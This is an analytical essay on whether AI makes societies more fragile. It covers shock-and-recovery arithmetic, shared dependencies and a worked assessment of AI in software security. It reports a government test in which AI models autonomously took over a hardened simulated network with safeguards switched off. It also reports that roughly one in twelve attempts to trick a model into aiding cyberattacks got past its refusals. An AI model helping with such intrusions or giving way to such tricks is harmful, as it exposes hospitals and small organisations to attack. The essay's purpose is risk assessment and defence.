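| AI's drafting score | Ana's output | Ben's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

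An experiment with the weaker AI would find that it closes the gap between the two workers entirely. With the stronger AI, the gap is larger than it was at the start, and Ben is now ahead because checking is the only skill on which they still differ. If the AI later also learned to check at a score of 10, both would produce 20 and the gap would disappear again. All of this can happen without any change in the workers or the institution that employs them.

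The Kenyan result could change for the same reason. An adviser that examined an owner's accounts and predicted that a discount would lose money would supply the judgment that weaker owners lacked. An agent that carried out the advice might help them even more, or it might let them make larger mistakes before noticing. The support-centre results are no more reliable as a guide, because those tools suggested messages and left the rest of the job to a person.

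Adoption figures have a similar limitation, because data on who chats with an assistant today cannot show whether poorer countries will catch up. Most of Nigeria's disadvantage in using Claude may come from cost, electricity and internet access, and some of these barriers could shrink quickly as AI becomes cheaper. But the most powerful systems may need so much computing power that only rich countries and companies can use them fully.

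Researchers could learn much more by repeating the same experiment as models improve. If they reran Otis and colleagues' randomized trial with similar businesses and a current agent, a change in the gap would show how far the original result depended on GPT-4's ability. They would need to test the old adviser alongside the new one, because Kenya's economy and its business owners' experience with AI have also changed since 2023.

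## Deciding whether a technology makes a society more fragile

Experiments on support agents, business owners and programmers measure how AI changes work under ordinary conditions. Fragility depends on what happens when something goes wrong, and a technology that helps under ordinary conditions can still make a crisis much worse. Suleyman calls this danger a "fragility amplifier", but he applies the phrase to several different things, so it needs a narrower definition before anyone can test it.

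### Suleyman's fragility amplifiers

Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), define fragility amplifiers as uses and effects of new technology that will "shake the already brittle foundations of the nation-state". They mainly mean AI and synthetic biology, which designs new organisms or redesigns existing ones. They describe a bargain in which citizens give the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. A fragility amplifier makes it harder for the state to provide them.

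This definition assumes that states are already brittle and that the technologies will destabilize them, both of which a study ought to test. If AI left states as strong as before, that would not refute the claim, because AI would fall outside the definition.

The idea of a fragility amplifier predates the term. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) argue that understanding the mechanisms that amplify fragility matters more than finding a system's weak points. They compare such mechanisms to protecting an injured limb for so long that it stiffens and becomes more vulnerable than it was before the injury.

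According to survival8's *Fragility Amplifiers (Ch10)* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter, Suleyman discusses five kinds of case:

- Cyberattacks like WannaCry, which locked British hospitals out of patient records in 2017, may give way to attacks by programs that keep adapting.
- Autonomous weapons put lethal force within reach of more people and make it harder to tell who used it. Suleyman's example is the remote-controlled, AI-assisted gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.
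- Disinformation, including fabricated video and audio, could destroy trust in any shared account of events.
- Laboratories could release dangerous organisms by accident.
- Automation could displace millions of workers, so that tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also list four features that make the new technologies hard to control, which Wally Boston's chapter-by-chapter summary, *The Coming Wave*, explains. Asymmetry means that a few people, or a single point of failure, can have an enormous effect. Hyper-evolution means that the technologies improve very fast, because engineers can perfect designs in simulation before they build anything. Omni-use means that one technology has so many uses that nobody can predict them all. Autonomy means that a system acts without a person approving each step. These features explain why a technology would be hard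 to contain, but a technology can be hard to contain without making a society fragile. For example, nobody could stop chess programs from spreading, but they haven't weakened any state.

Suleyman's view has much in common with the amplification thesis. *The Coming Wave*, a short summary by Bhaskar and Suleyman for an online book club, describes AI as an extension of people's best and worst selves that can enhance every kind of motive. In the book itself, they write that when technology fails society, the cause lies in the technology's context, including how people govern it and what they use it for.

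Several reviewers think the book exaggerates. US Air Force captain Brad Worley, in Air University's *The Coming Wave*, calls it overly alarmist and objects that it neglects gradual adaptation, which could lead to other outcomes. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave* (2024), call many of its proposals naive and expect historians of technology to find the wave metaphor simplistic. A LessWrong reviewer, in a post also titled *The Coming Wave*, finds Suleyman mostly vague about what failure would look like. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in *The Coming Wave*, a review for a US military journal, accept his account of the problem but doubt that nation-states can solve it without giving up some sovereignty.

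Suleyman expected to be called alarmist. He attributes much of the resistance to "pessimism aversion", a reluctance to face dark prospects. That may be true of some critics, but it does not show that they are wrong, because people can be just as reluctant to face a prospect that turns out to be a false alarm. His better reply is that even a slim chance of a large enough catastrophe deserves attention. Worley's point about adaptation raises the factual question of whether societies learn to defend and repair themselves as fast as a technology creates new ways to harm them.

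### Shocks and the response to them

Suleyman's list mixes technologies that cause more shocks with technologies that weaken a society's response to any shock. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) separates a hazard, which is an event or process that could do damage, from vulnerability, which is the property of a system that determines how large the damage will be. The paper uses "amplification" for the process by which an event causes far more damage than its direct impact. For instance, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and caused billions of dollars in lost trade. This amplification of a shock is separate from the amplification thesis.

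In these terms, laboratory accidents and autonomous weapons are mainly hazards. Automation mainly increases vulnerability, because it can leave a government with less revenue to respond to any emergency, whether a flood or an epidemic. A cyberattack is a hazard, but it can spread further when more organisations run the same software. Disinformation can be a hazard, as when a fake report that a bank is failing starts a run on it. It can also increase vulnerability, because people who no longer believe officials may ignore an evacuation order.

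The distinction matters because the problems need different remedies. Stricter laboratory rules can prevent leaks, but they don't help a hospital that cannot work without its computers.

The distinction also affects which evidence is relevant. Wally Boston repeats an estimate that Suleyman takes from a 2014 American risk assessment, which put the chance of a major laboratory leak over ten years at 91 percent and the chance of a resulting pandemic at 27 percent. Those figures are alarming if they are right, but they describe a hazard that existed before today's AI. Showing that AI is making it worse would require a comparable estimate for laboratories that use AI.

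Political scientists already measure the fragility of states, but their measures also mix causes and effects. *Rethinking State fragility* (2023) describes a wide range of indicators, including coups, riots, corruption and trust in government, that are not all consistent with one another. An index that counts riots as part of fragility can't be used to explain why riots break out, and it would rise after a wave of riots even if the government had handled them well.

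### Harm that grows faster than the shock

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, offer a more precise approach. They observe that a large stone hurts more than the same weight in pebbles. Likewise, jumping from a height of thirty feet does far more damage than about nine thousand hops of one millimetre, which add up to the same height. If H(z) is the harm from a shock of size z, then for a fragile system

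H(2z) > 2H(z)

This holds only up to the point where the system breaks, since a broken cup has little left to lose.

Taleb and Douady argue that for anything that has survived for long, harm must grow faster than the size of the shock. The Earth has about 8,000 tiny earthquakes a day, and if each did damage in proportion to its size, together they would have destroyed our buildings long ago. Almost everything is therefore fragile by this test, so we learn very little by calling a society fragile. It is more useful to ask whether harm grows more steeply with the size of a shock once the society depends on a particular technology.

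Taleb and Douady use this inequality to detect fragility, which they define as how sensitive a system's worst losses are to variation in what happens to it. A hospital with 30 spare beds shows how the test and the definition are connected. If 20 extra patients arrive every week, it turns nobody away. If none arrive one week and 40 the next, the average is still 20, but the added variation alone makes the hospital turn away 10 people every second week.

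Their method doesn't require knowing how likely a large shock is. They compare it to measuring a child with a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. A hospital can work out how it would cope with 20, 40 or 80 extra patients without predicting when the next epidemic will come.

But the ratio of harms can mislead. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems for assigning beds and staff.

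| | Patients harmed in a surge of 20 | Patients harmed in a surge of 40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| System A | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| System B | 1 | 30 | 30 |

Both systems raise the ratio, but the hospital does better with System A than without it in either surge. System B makes the large surge worse, perhaps because it fails when demand exceeds anything in its training data. In a year with only small surges, the two systems' results would look the same.

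A testable definition should therefore include the harm from large shocks as well as the ratio. For a given system and kind of shock, a use of a technology is a fragility amplifier if large shocks do more harm once the system depends on it, and if this increase is greatest where the system was already weak. The second condition is the interaction test again, with harm as the outcome and earlier weakness as the prior state. A technology that added the same harm everywhere would make societies more fragile without amplifying the fragility they already had.

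### How shocks, damage and recovery combine

A society's total losses also depend on how often shocks occur. A simple formula combines the three factors:

expected yearly loss = shocks per year × damage per day × days to recover

Suppose attackers shut down a port's computers twice a year, recovery takes three days, and each day without the computers costs the port $1 million. The port loses $6 million a year. If all three factors double, it loses 4 × 6 × $2 million = $48 million a year, eight times as much.

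The formula supports Suleyman's decision to consider his cases together. A technology that makes each factor 50 percent worse multiplies the loss by about 3.4, while one that doubles a single factor only doubles the loss. Worley's gradual adaptation could also work under this formula, because halving the recovery time cancels out a doubling of attacks.

But the factors can affect one another. Suppose the port has a single repair team that needs 10 days to fix the damage from an attack. The team keeps up if attacks come every 15 days, but if they come every 7.5 days, it falls further behind with each one and the port never fully recovers. So a technology that only makes shocks more frequent can make a society more fragile by using up its capacity for repair.

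### Many parts, shared backups

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, explains how ordinary technical progress can have the same effect without any attacker. Suppose a system needs all of its parts to work, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ in a given year. The chance that the system fails is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

Here ∏ means multiplying together each part's chance of surviving the year. Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on remote servers. If a dairy farm keeps its inventory on someone else's server, it could lose track of its supplies during an outage and eventually be unable to feed its cows.

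The table applies the formula to hypothetical systems in which every part and backup has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year.

| System | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 necessary parts | 3.0 percent |
| 50 necessary parts | 39.5 percent |
| 50 parts, each with an independent backup | 0.5 percent |
| 50 parts with backups, where one failure in ten disables both | 5.3 percent |
| 50 parts with backups that always fail together with the original | 39.5 percent |

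Independent backups make a system much less likely to fail. If a part and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, both will fail in the same year only about once every 10,000 years. But if a tenth of the part's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, the system will fail about ten times as often.

Carmakers discovered such a common dependence in 2011. They had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains and had several suppliers of metallic paint. But all of them got their pigment from a single factory, and that year's tsunami in Japan shut it down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing companies, which found that 12 to 13 percent of their direct suppliers relied on the same second-tier suppliers. Even suppliers that don't share a source may share a method. The security flaw known as Spectre affected computer processors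 from different manufacturers because they all used the same technique for guessing which instructions would come next.

Shared dependence on a technology can make each user safer while making the group more fragile. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

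When many people depend on the same system, failures happen together, even if the average number stays the same. Suppose 1,000 farms each have a 1 percent chance of losing their irrigation system in any year. If the systems are independent, about ten farms lose theirs in a typical year, and their neighbours can help. If all the farms depend on one server that fails once a century, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 farms lose irrigation in the same year. Since harm grows faster than the size of the shock, the shared server is much more dangerous. Most farmers would never see it fail during their careers, so they would think it perfectly reliable.

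How far a failure spreads also depends on the slack between the parts. A factory with a month's stock of components can survive a two-week interruption at its supplier, but one that relies on hourly deliveries stops the same day. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described systems with very little slack as tightly coupled. He argued that if such a system is also too complex for anyone to foresee how its parts will interact, serious accidents are a normal result of its design, even when everyone is reasonably careful.

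Perrow thought complex, tightly coupled systems were hard to manage. Operators need the freedom to respond to unexpected interactions on the spot, but tight coupling leaves them so little time that they have to follow instructions set in advance. Adding safety devices does not always help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

### A checklist

These mechanisms suggest six questions to ask about a technology. For each, an assessor should compare a system that uses the technology with the same system before adoption, or with similar systems that do not use it.

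| Question | Evidence that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it cheapen harm faster than defence? | The cost of a successful attack falls faster than the cost of preventing one or repairing the damage |
| Does it tighten coupling? | Stocks and spare capacity shrink, and faults reach other organisations sooner |
| Does it create common dependence? | The failure of one supplier, component or method would stop more organisations, including their backups |
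| Does it remove fallbacks and skills? | In drills without the technology, an organisation does worse than it did before adopting it |
| Does it outrun repair? | New faults appear faster than people can fix them |
| Does it weaken the institutions that respond? | Emergency services lose money or staff, or fewer people follow official warnings |

People often give only half of the evidence on whether a technology makes harm cheaper. Wally Boston's summary reports that anyone can buy a machine for making DNA for as little as $25,000, which seems to help attackers. It also reports that the cost of reading a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to under $1,000 in 2022. Cheaper reading of DNA helps doctors identify a new disease. An assessor would have to compare the cost of an entire attack with the cost of an entire defence, including making and distributing vaccines.

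Common dependence is hard to find by asking organisations. In 2010, a carmaker could truthfully have told an assessor that it had several paint suppliers. An assessor therefore has to trace the suppliers' own suppliers or study an actual interruption. Manheim mentions an outage at Salesforce, a service many companies use to keep track of customers, which briefly stopped sales work across several industries. Researchers could compare companies that relied on such a service with similar companies that did not, to measure how much damage the dependence caused and how long recovery took.

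Lost skills are even harder to see. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how a company could lose them without noticing. An AI system produces plausible work, so managers conclude that it has replaced their employees' abilities, and they hire fewer beginners. Output stays high, but fewer people learn how the company's systems work and why. The company discovers the loss only when something unusual breaks and nobody knows how to fix it.

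Rohde builds this account from other people's research and does not measure the loss. One of the few direct observations is evidence against such a loss, because the support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study kept some of their extra speed when the AI crashed. But those agents were still dealing with customers themselves, and Rohde is mainly concerned about people who never get the chance to learn. A drill should therefore measure both how many people can do the work without AI and how well each of them does it.

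A growing backlog of repairs is easier to measure, but it matters only if people are using the faulty things. A backlog of known faults in working power stations would be dangerous immediately, unlike a backlog of untested scientific hypotheses.

Suleyman's argument about automation and the institutions that respond to it is open to dispute. The LessWrong reviewer points out that many governments coped with sudden job losses at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, at least for a year. The reviewer also thinks that taxes on gains from AI companies' shares could make up for lower taxes on wages. That objection is reasonable for countries where the shareholders live, but less convincing for countries that lose jobs to AI and have no claim on the profits.

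The usual figures on disinformation measure exposure, which doesn't show whether it weakens a society's response to threats. For example, according to Wally Boston's summary, Russian agents produced more than 80,000 pieces of content around the 2016 American election, and this content reached over 100 million Americans. To show a weaker response, researchers would need to find that people who saw such content were less likely to follow a flood warning or take a recommended vaccine than similar people who did not.

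One yes answer can be decisive while others may hardly matter, so counting them does not measure fragility. The same property can help in small shocks and do harm in large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that trade links let a region with a poor harvest import food, but also let a large disruption spread from one region to the next. An assessor should therefore specify the size of the shock and estimate how each property affects the number of shocks, the damage they cause and the recovery time.

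### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim suggests that if technology continues to develop indefinitely, civilisation will become more fragile until it is almost certain to suffer a shock large enough to cause complete collapse. He presents this fragile world hypothesis as an addition to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns inventions that would devastate civilisation by default. In Manheim's hypothesis, no single invention has to be dangerous, because harmless ones can accumulate into a system that cannot withstand a failure. Nobody has to intend harm either, so better policing would not remove the risk.

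The hypothesis rests on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it would fail if any of them were false:

- In at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport, new technology continues to favour efficiency over resilience.
- Economic growth does not produce such abundance that everyone can easily afford robust systems.
- Fragility remains hard to identify, so that at least some failures come as a surprise.

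Fragile individual systems can lead to total collapse only if three other conditions hold. First, people must be unable to return to simpler technology. Manheim thinks this is often realistic, because companies scrap old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it leave. Second, failures must be rare enough that, before a system breaks, people build far more on top of it than they could replace. Third, failures must either spread from one system to the next or hit many systems at once through a common dependence.

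Computer networks seem to be a counterexample to the idea that complexity inevitably brings fragility. Individual computers fail all the time, yet their networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim replies that such designs tolerate only the faults that their engineers expected. Companies also save money by keeping only the backups they need for the reliability they have planned, which leaves little protection against anything else. This is a good reply to the idea that networks are safe from everything, but the counterexample still shows that people can prevent fragility in a complex system when they have a reason to.

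Manheim doubts that companies have enough reason to pay for safety. Suppose a company worth $10 million has a 1 percent chance of a failure that would destroy it and cost everyone else $90 million. Removing that risk is worth $100,000 to the owners and $1 million to society, so the owners will refuse to pay $500,000 for a safeguard that society should want. Moderate spending on safety may even make the eventual failure larger, because failures become rarer and people build more complicated, interdependent systems between them.

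Manheim's account of these incentives is more convincing than his conclusion about the inevitability of collapse. Even a small, constant risk makes collapse almost certain over an indefinite period. A 0.1 percent chance each year, for example, becomes a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. The hypothesis therefore gives no particular reason to expect collapse this century, and Manheim himself writes that the risk in modern farming is probably not yet critical. The assumption that fragility stays hard to identify is also weaker than it was, because AI can search for hidden faults, although attackers can use it for the same purpose.

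### Technologies that reduce fragility

Manheim mainly recommends investing deliberately in technologies that promote resilience. One of his examples is computing spread across many machines that can keep working when some of them fail, which arguably makes a system both more efficient and more robust. Another is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof could guarantee that a fault in one program will not spread to others in the ways the specification covers.

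Mobile phones on the Kerala coast also reduced fragility to one kind of shock, because an unusually large catch at one beach did much less harm once fishermen could find buyers elsewhere. If fishermen forgot how to sell without phones, a long network failure might hurt them more than before, but Jensen's results show no sign that this happened.

Diversity often protects better than duplication. Manheim draws on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who showed that ecosystems recover from damage partly because different species can do the same job. A disease that kills one pollinating insect may spare another. Two copies of the same program, however, contain the same faults. A hospital that keeps its most important records on paper has a slow, inconvenient backup that no computer fault can disable. Arnscheidt and colleagues warn that the world relies increasingly on a few staple grains, which raises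 yields in normal years but makes the food supply more vulnerable if one grain fails.

Technologies that people buy for resilience need the same scrutiny as any other. Solar panels and batteries can keep a clinic running through a power cut, but many rooftop systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, to protect the people repairing the lines. A clinic needs equipment that can run separately from the grid, and it should test this before an emergency. Clinics could also replace their shared dependence on the grid with another shared dependence. If every clinic in a region bought batteries that one manufacturer controlled over the internet, a single faulty update could disable all the batteries.

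## A worked assessment: AI and the security of common software

Most organisations depend on software that they did not write and cannot inspect, so one flaw in a popular program can expose millions of them. AI has become good at finding such flaws, which helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. This makes software security a useful case for applying the six questions of the fragility checklist. A clinic can fall victim to an AI-assisted attack without using any AI itself, so this assessment compares the years before attackers and defenders had capable AI with the years since.

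### WannaCry

On Friday 12 May 2017, the WannaCry program spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was not the specific target, but NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm that day. In the evening, a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped the program from locking more machines. By then it had disrupted 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, according to Tripwire's *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds*. Another 603 NHS organisations reported infections, including 595 family doctors' practices.

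Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack, but many NHS organisations had not installed it. IBTimes UK quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, as calling the attack "relatively unsophisticated" and saying that basic security practice could have prevented it. The National Audit Office also found that the Department of Health had received a warning about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry. The department had some work under way, but did not formally respond in writing until two months after the attack.

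The NHS was therefore fragile because it was slow to install fixes. A better tool for finding flaws would not have protected it, since Microsoft had already fixed the one the attackers used. The attackers didn't need AI. For AI to count as a fragility amplifier here, it has to leave organisations that take months to fix known flaws worse off than they already were.

### What AI offers attackers

The best evidence on AI-driven attacks is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute built a simulated company network, hardened it against intruders and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost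 for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

Three features of the test made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. A company with alert staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. The test therefore shows what the models can do to an unattended network, like those of many small organisations at night but unlike a large bank's.

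Safeguards affect how many people can use this ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in tests that tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try more than once, although OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. Safeguards would be much less effective on a model that anyone could download, because its users could remove them.

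These abilities have also grown quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full simulated attacks, so the progress was not limited to one company. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest network. The institute says its December result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI reserves that rating for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

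Cheaper attacks should raise the risk most for organisations whose main protection was that attacking them cost more than it earned. Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to break into a network, and a small clinic would pay at most $5,000 to get its files back. A criminal would lose money by attacking the clinic. If an AI attempt costs $168 and one in ten succeeds, the criminal spends an average of $1,680 for each $5,000 ransom, and the clinic becomes a target. A bank with millions to lose was already worth attacking at $20,000. These figures are invented, and they leave out a criminal's other costs, such as collecting the money without getting caught.

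### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before criminals do. In 2026, AI-assisted audits exposed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers named the pair PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let a stranger without a password run their own code on a server.

A human developer first noticed the problem in 2024 while repairing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The developer was working for the foundation, a non-profit that supports the language. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree on one, and nobody had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the problem. Work stalled and restarted for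 months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

The audits ended the deadlock. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif showed that an attacker could use it to take control of a server. Fixing the problem became the foundation's top priority and took ten more weeks.

The foundation planned to keep the details secret until it released the fix on 22 October. But on 17 October, a decoy server that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Rumours spread online on 20 October. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Early the next day Chainguard, a software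 distributor, released the fix before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to study it.

PHP released the official fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, a day ahead of plan. The American cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install it immediately and said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (gHale, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*, 2026). Security agencies also advised organisations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. Hundreds of websites went offline that day, including government ones. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that limited access to their sites (Irei, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

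The attacks that followed were mostly feeble. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by CrowdSec, a company that sells protection against such attacks, counted attempts to use the flaws from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. Half of the addresses sent a single request, although the known techniques need several. On 24 October a researcher confirmed that attackers had run code on decoy servers. Two security companies announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. CISA added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. However, its definition of exploitation includes failed attempts (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

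Researchers at the security company Dream later found traces of the most serious attack, which appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. It had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. According to the researchers' account, which Tsai quotes, the attackers combined the PHP flaws with a separate one.

Twenty-five servers is far fewer than WannaCry's 200,000 computers, but the emergency fix cannot explain most of the difference. By 27 October, a little over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet had installed it, so about three-quarters were probably still exposed. A likelier explanation is that the flaws are very hard to exploit on a busy server, where other visitors' requests keep rearranging the memory an attacker needs to control. The security practitioner Sanabria wrote, "We lucked out," and warned that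 somebody would probably build a reliable attack in time. CrowdSec reports that the number of sources attacking an earlier flaw, React2Shell, grew 27-fold between its second and sixth days. A PHP flaw as easy to exploit as React2Shell could have caused a disaster that week.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Fixing PHP was hard, but the developers could at least send the same update to everyone. A weakness in a widely used encryption method would be harder to fix, because banks, phones and governments would all have to replace the method while still communicating with one another.

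AI has started to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results from July. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considered the timing ideal because people are already choosing new algorithms and can reject the weak ones before relying on them.

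By December the findings had become more sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). On 5 December, the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

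Outsiders cannot check that assurance while the findings are secret. The NSA's request is also hard to interpret, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and a pause could serve either purpose. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The PHP case supports her argument, because Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem on the same day, and a hostile group with similar tools might have found it too. Secrecy is still worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare replacements, but it would be unwise to count on having years.

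### The checklist, item by item

In these verdicts, a system is maintained if its operator, or a company acting for the operator, installs fixes promptly. It is neglected if nobody installs updates or if updates are no longer released for it.

| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cheapen harm faster than defence? | Yes for neglected systems, unclear for maintained ones | Medium |
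| Does it tighten coupling? | Probably, by leaving less time to install fixes | Low |
| Does it create common dependence? | Very little so far | High |
| Does it remove fallbacks and skills? | No sign of it | Low |
| Does it outrun repair? | Yes for neglected systems | Medium |
| Does it weaken the institutions that respond? | Not so far | Low |

**Cost of harm and defence.** AI has made it easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws, but defenders also have to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. In the PHP case, Calif's audit produced its main result within two weeks. The fix took another ten weeks and is still missing from many servers, and an attacker needs only one of them. Maintained systems benefit from earlier discovery, so the balance there could favour either side. Confidence is only medium because nobody has published what a successful attack on a real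 company costs with and without AI.

**Coupling.** The slack in software security is the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. The NHS had 59 days before WannaCry, while the first recorded attempt on PHP came four days before the fix. AI may not explain the difference, because attackers have long used flaws before software makers fixed them. Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that attempts against cPanel, a program for managing web servers, began about 64 days before the public warning, and it does not mention AI. A leak could also explain the early PHP attempt. AI should make it quicker to turn a published fix into an attack, but these cases do not show how much quicker.

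**Common dependence.** Websites, old routers, office storage devices and some products from Cisco and Oracle relied on PHP long before AI could audit it. AI exposed this existing dependence. A new kind of dependence could develop if everyone used the same few models to search for flaws, because everyone would then miss the same flaws. For now, PHP's maintainers use tools from several companies and receive reports from human researchers.

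**Fallbacks and skills.** The scarcest resource in October was developers who understand PHP's core, and there were already few of them in 2024. The PHP Foundation says AI helps it check and sort reports, while a person makes every decision and works on every fix. AI-generated results in cryptography may even increase the demand for experts. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running it, but experts often have to judge subtler claims, even those with a computer-checked proof. Confidence is low because there has been no drill in which maintainers had to work without AI.

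**Repair.** PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October. It also worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, which took time from the people who write the fixes. Getting fixes installed is a larger problem. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, version 8.1 and everything older will receive no official fix. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems may never get one. In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened a similar route, so even careful operators had to start again. Old, abandoned servers were already a danger before AI, but each new discovery gives attackers another way into them.

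**Responding institutions.** The PHP Foundation is stronger than it was in 2024. It set up a second security team in May, hired more people and is helping the original team move from consensus to majority decisions. It did much of this before the October emergency. But warnings that October might bring attacks on a huge scale proved largely wrong, and Irei asks in a postmortem whether the industry overreacted. If operators conclude that it did, they may stop heeding warnings, and fewer of them may work through the night in the next emergency.

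### Who becomes more fragile

A fragility amplifier makes large shocks more harmful, and it increases the harm most where systems were already weak. The second condition looks likely to hold for AI. In Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), Justin Timothy of the security firm GuidePoint said that the largest organisations were installing the fix immediately, and that small and medium businesses without a security budget would suffer most. Access to the best defensive AI follows a similar pattern. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme that lets large firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build OpenAI's specialised security models into the products they sell. Organisations that don't buy those products get no direct benefit from the programme.

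However, an organization's security depends less on its size than on whether someone maintains its software. The web host DreamHost installed the fix across its entire network, which protected customers who may never have heard of PHP. Those customers benefited from what someone else did, like the Kerala fishermen who earned more because other boats had phones. A tiny shop whose website is on a well-run host may be safer than a hospital with a forgotten server. A charity can get similar protection by paying someone else to maintain its software, without hiring any security staff.

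AI is therefore probably a fragility amplifier for neglected software (medium confidence). Attackers can examine more targets, researchers find flaws faster, and nobody installs the fixes. For maintained software, AI has probably reduced fragility so far, because it led to the repair of a suspected but neglected flaw in PHP before attackers had a reliable way to exploit it. Confidence in this second judgment is low because the flaws might have been easier to exploit and the cryptographic weaknesses could prove much harder to repair. Neither judgment draws on evidence from a large disaster, because none has happened yet.

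In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that hospitals, water plants and other essential services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or protection against such attacks, so the letter alone is weak evidence that time is short. The institute's test result in December makes the warning considerably more credible.

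### Data that would change the verdict

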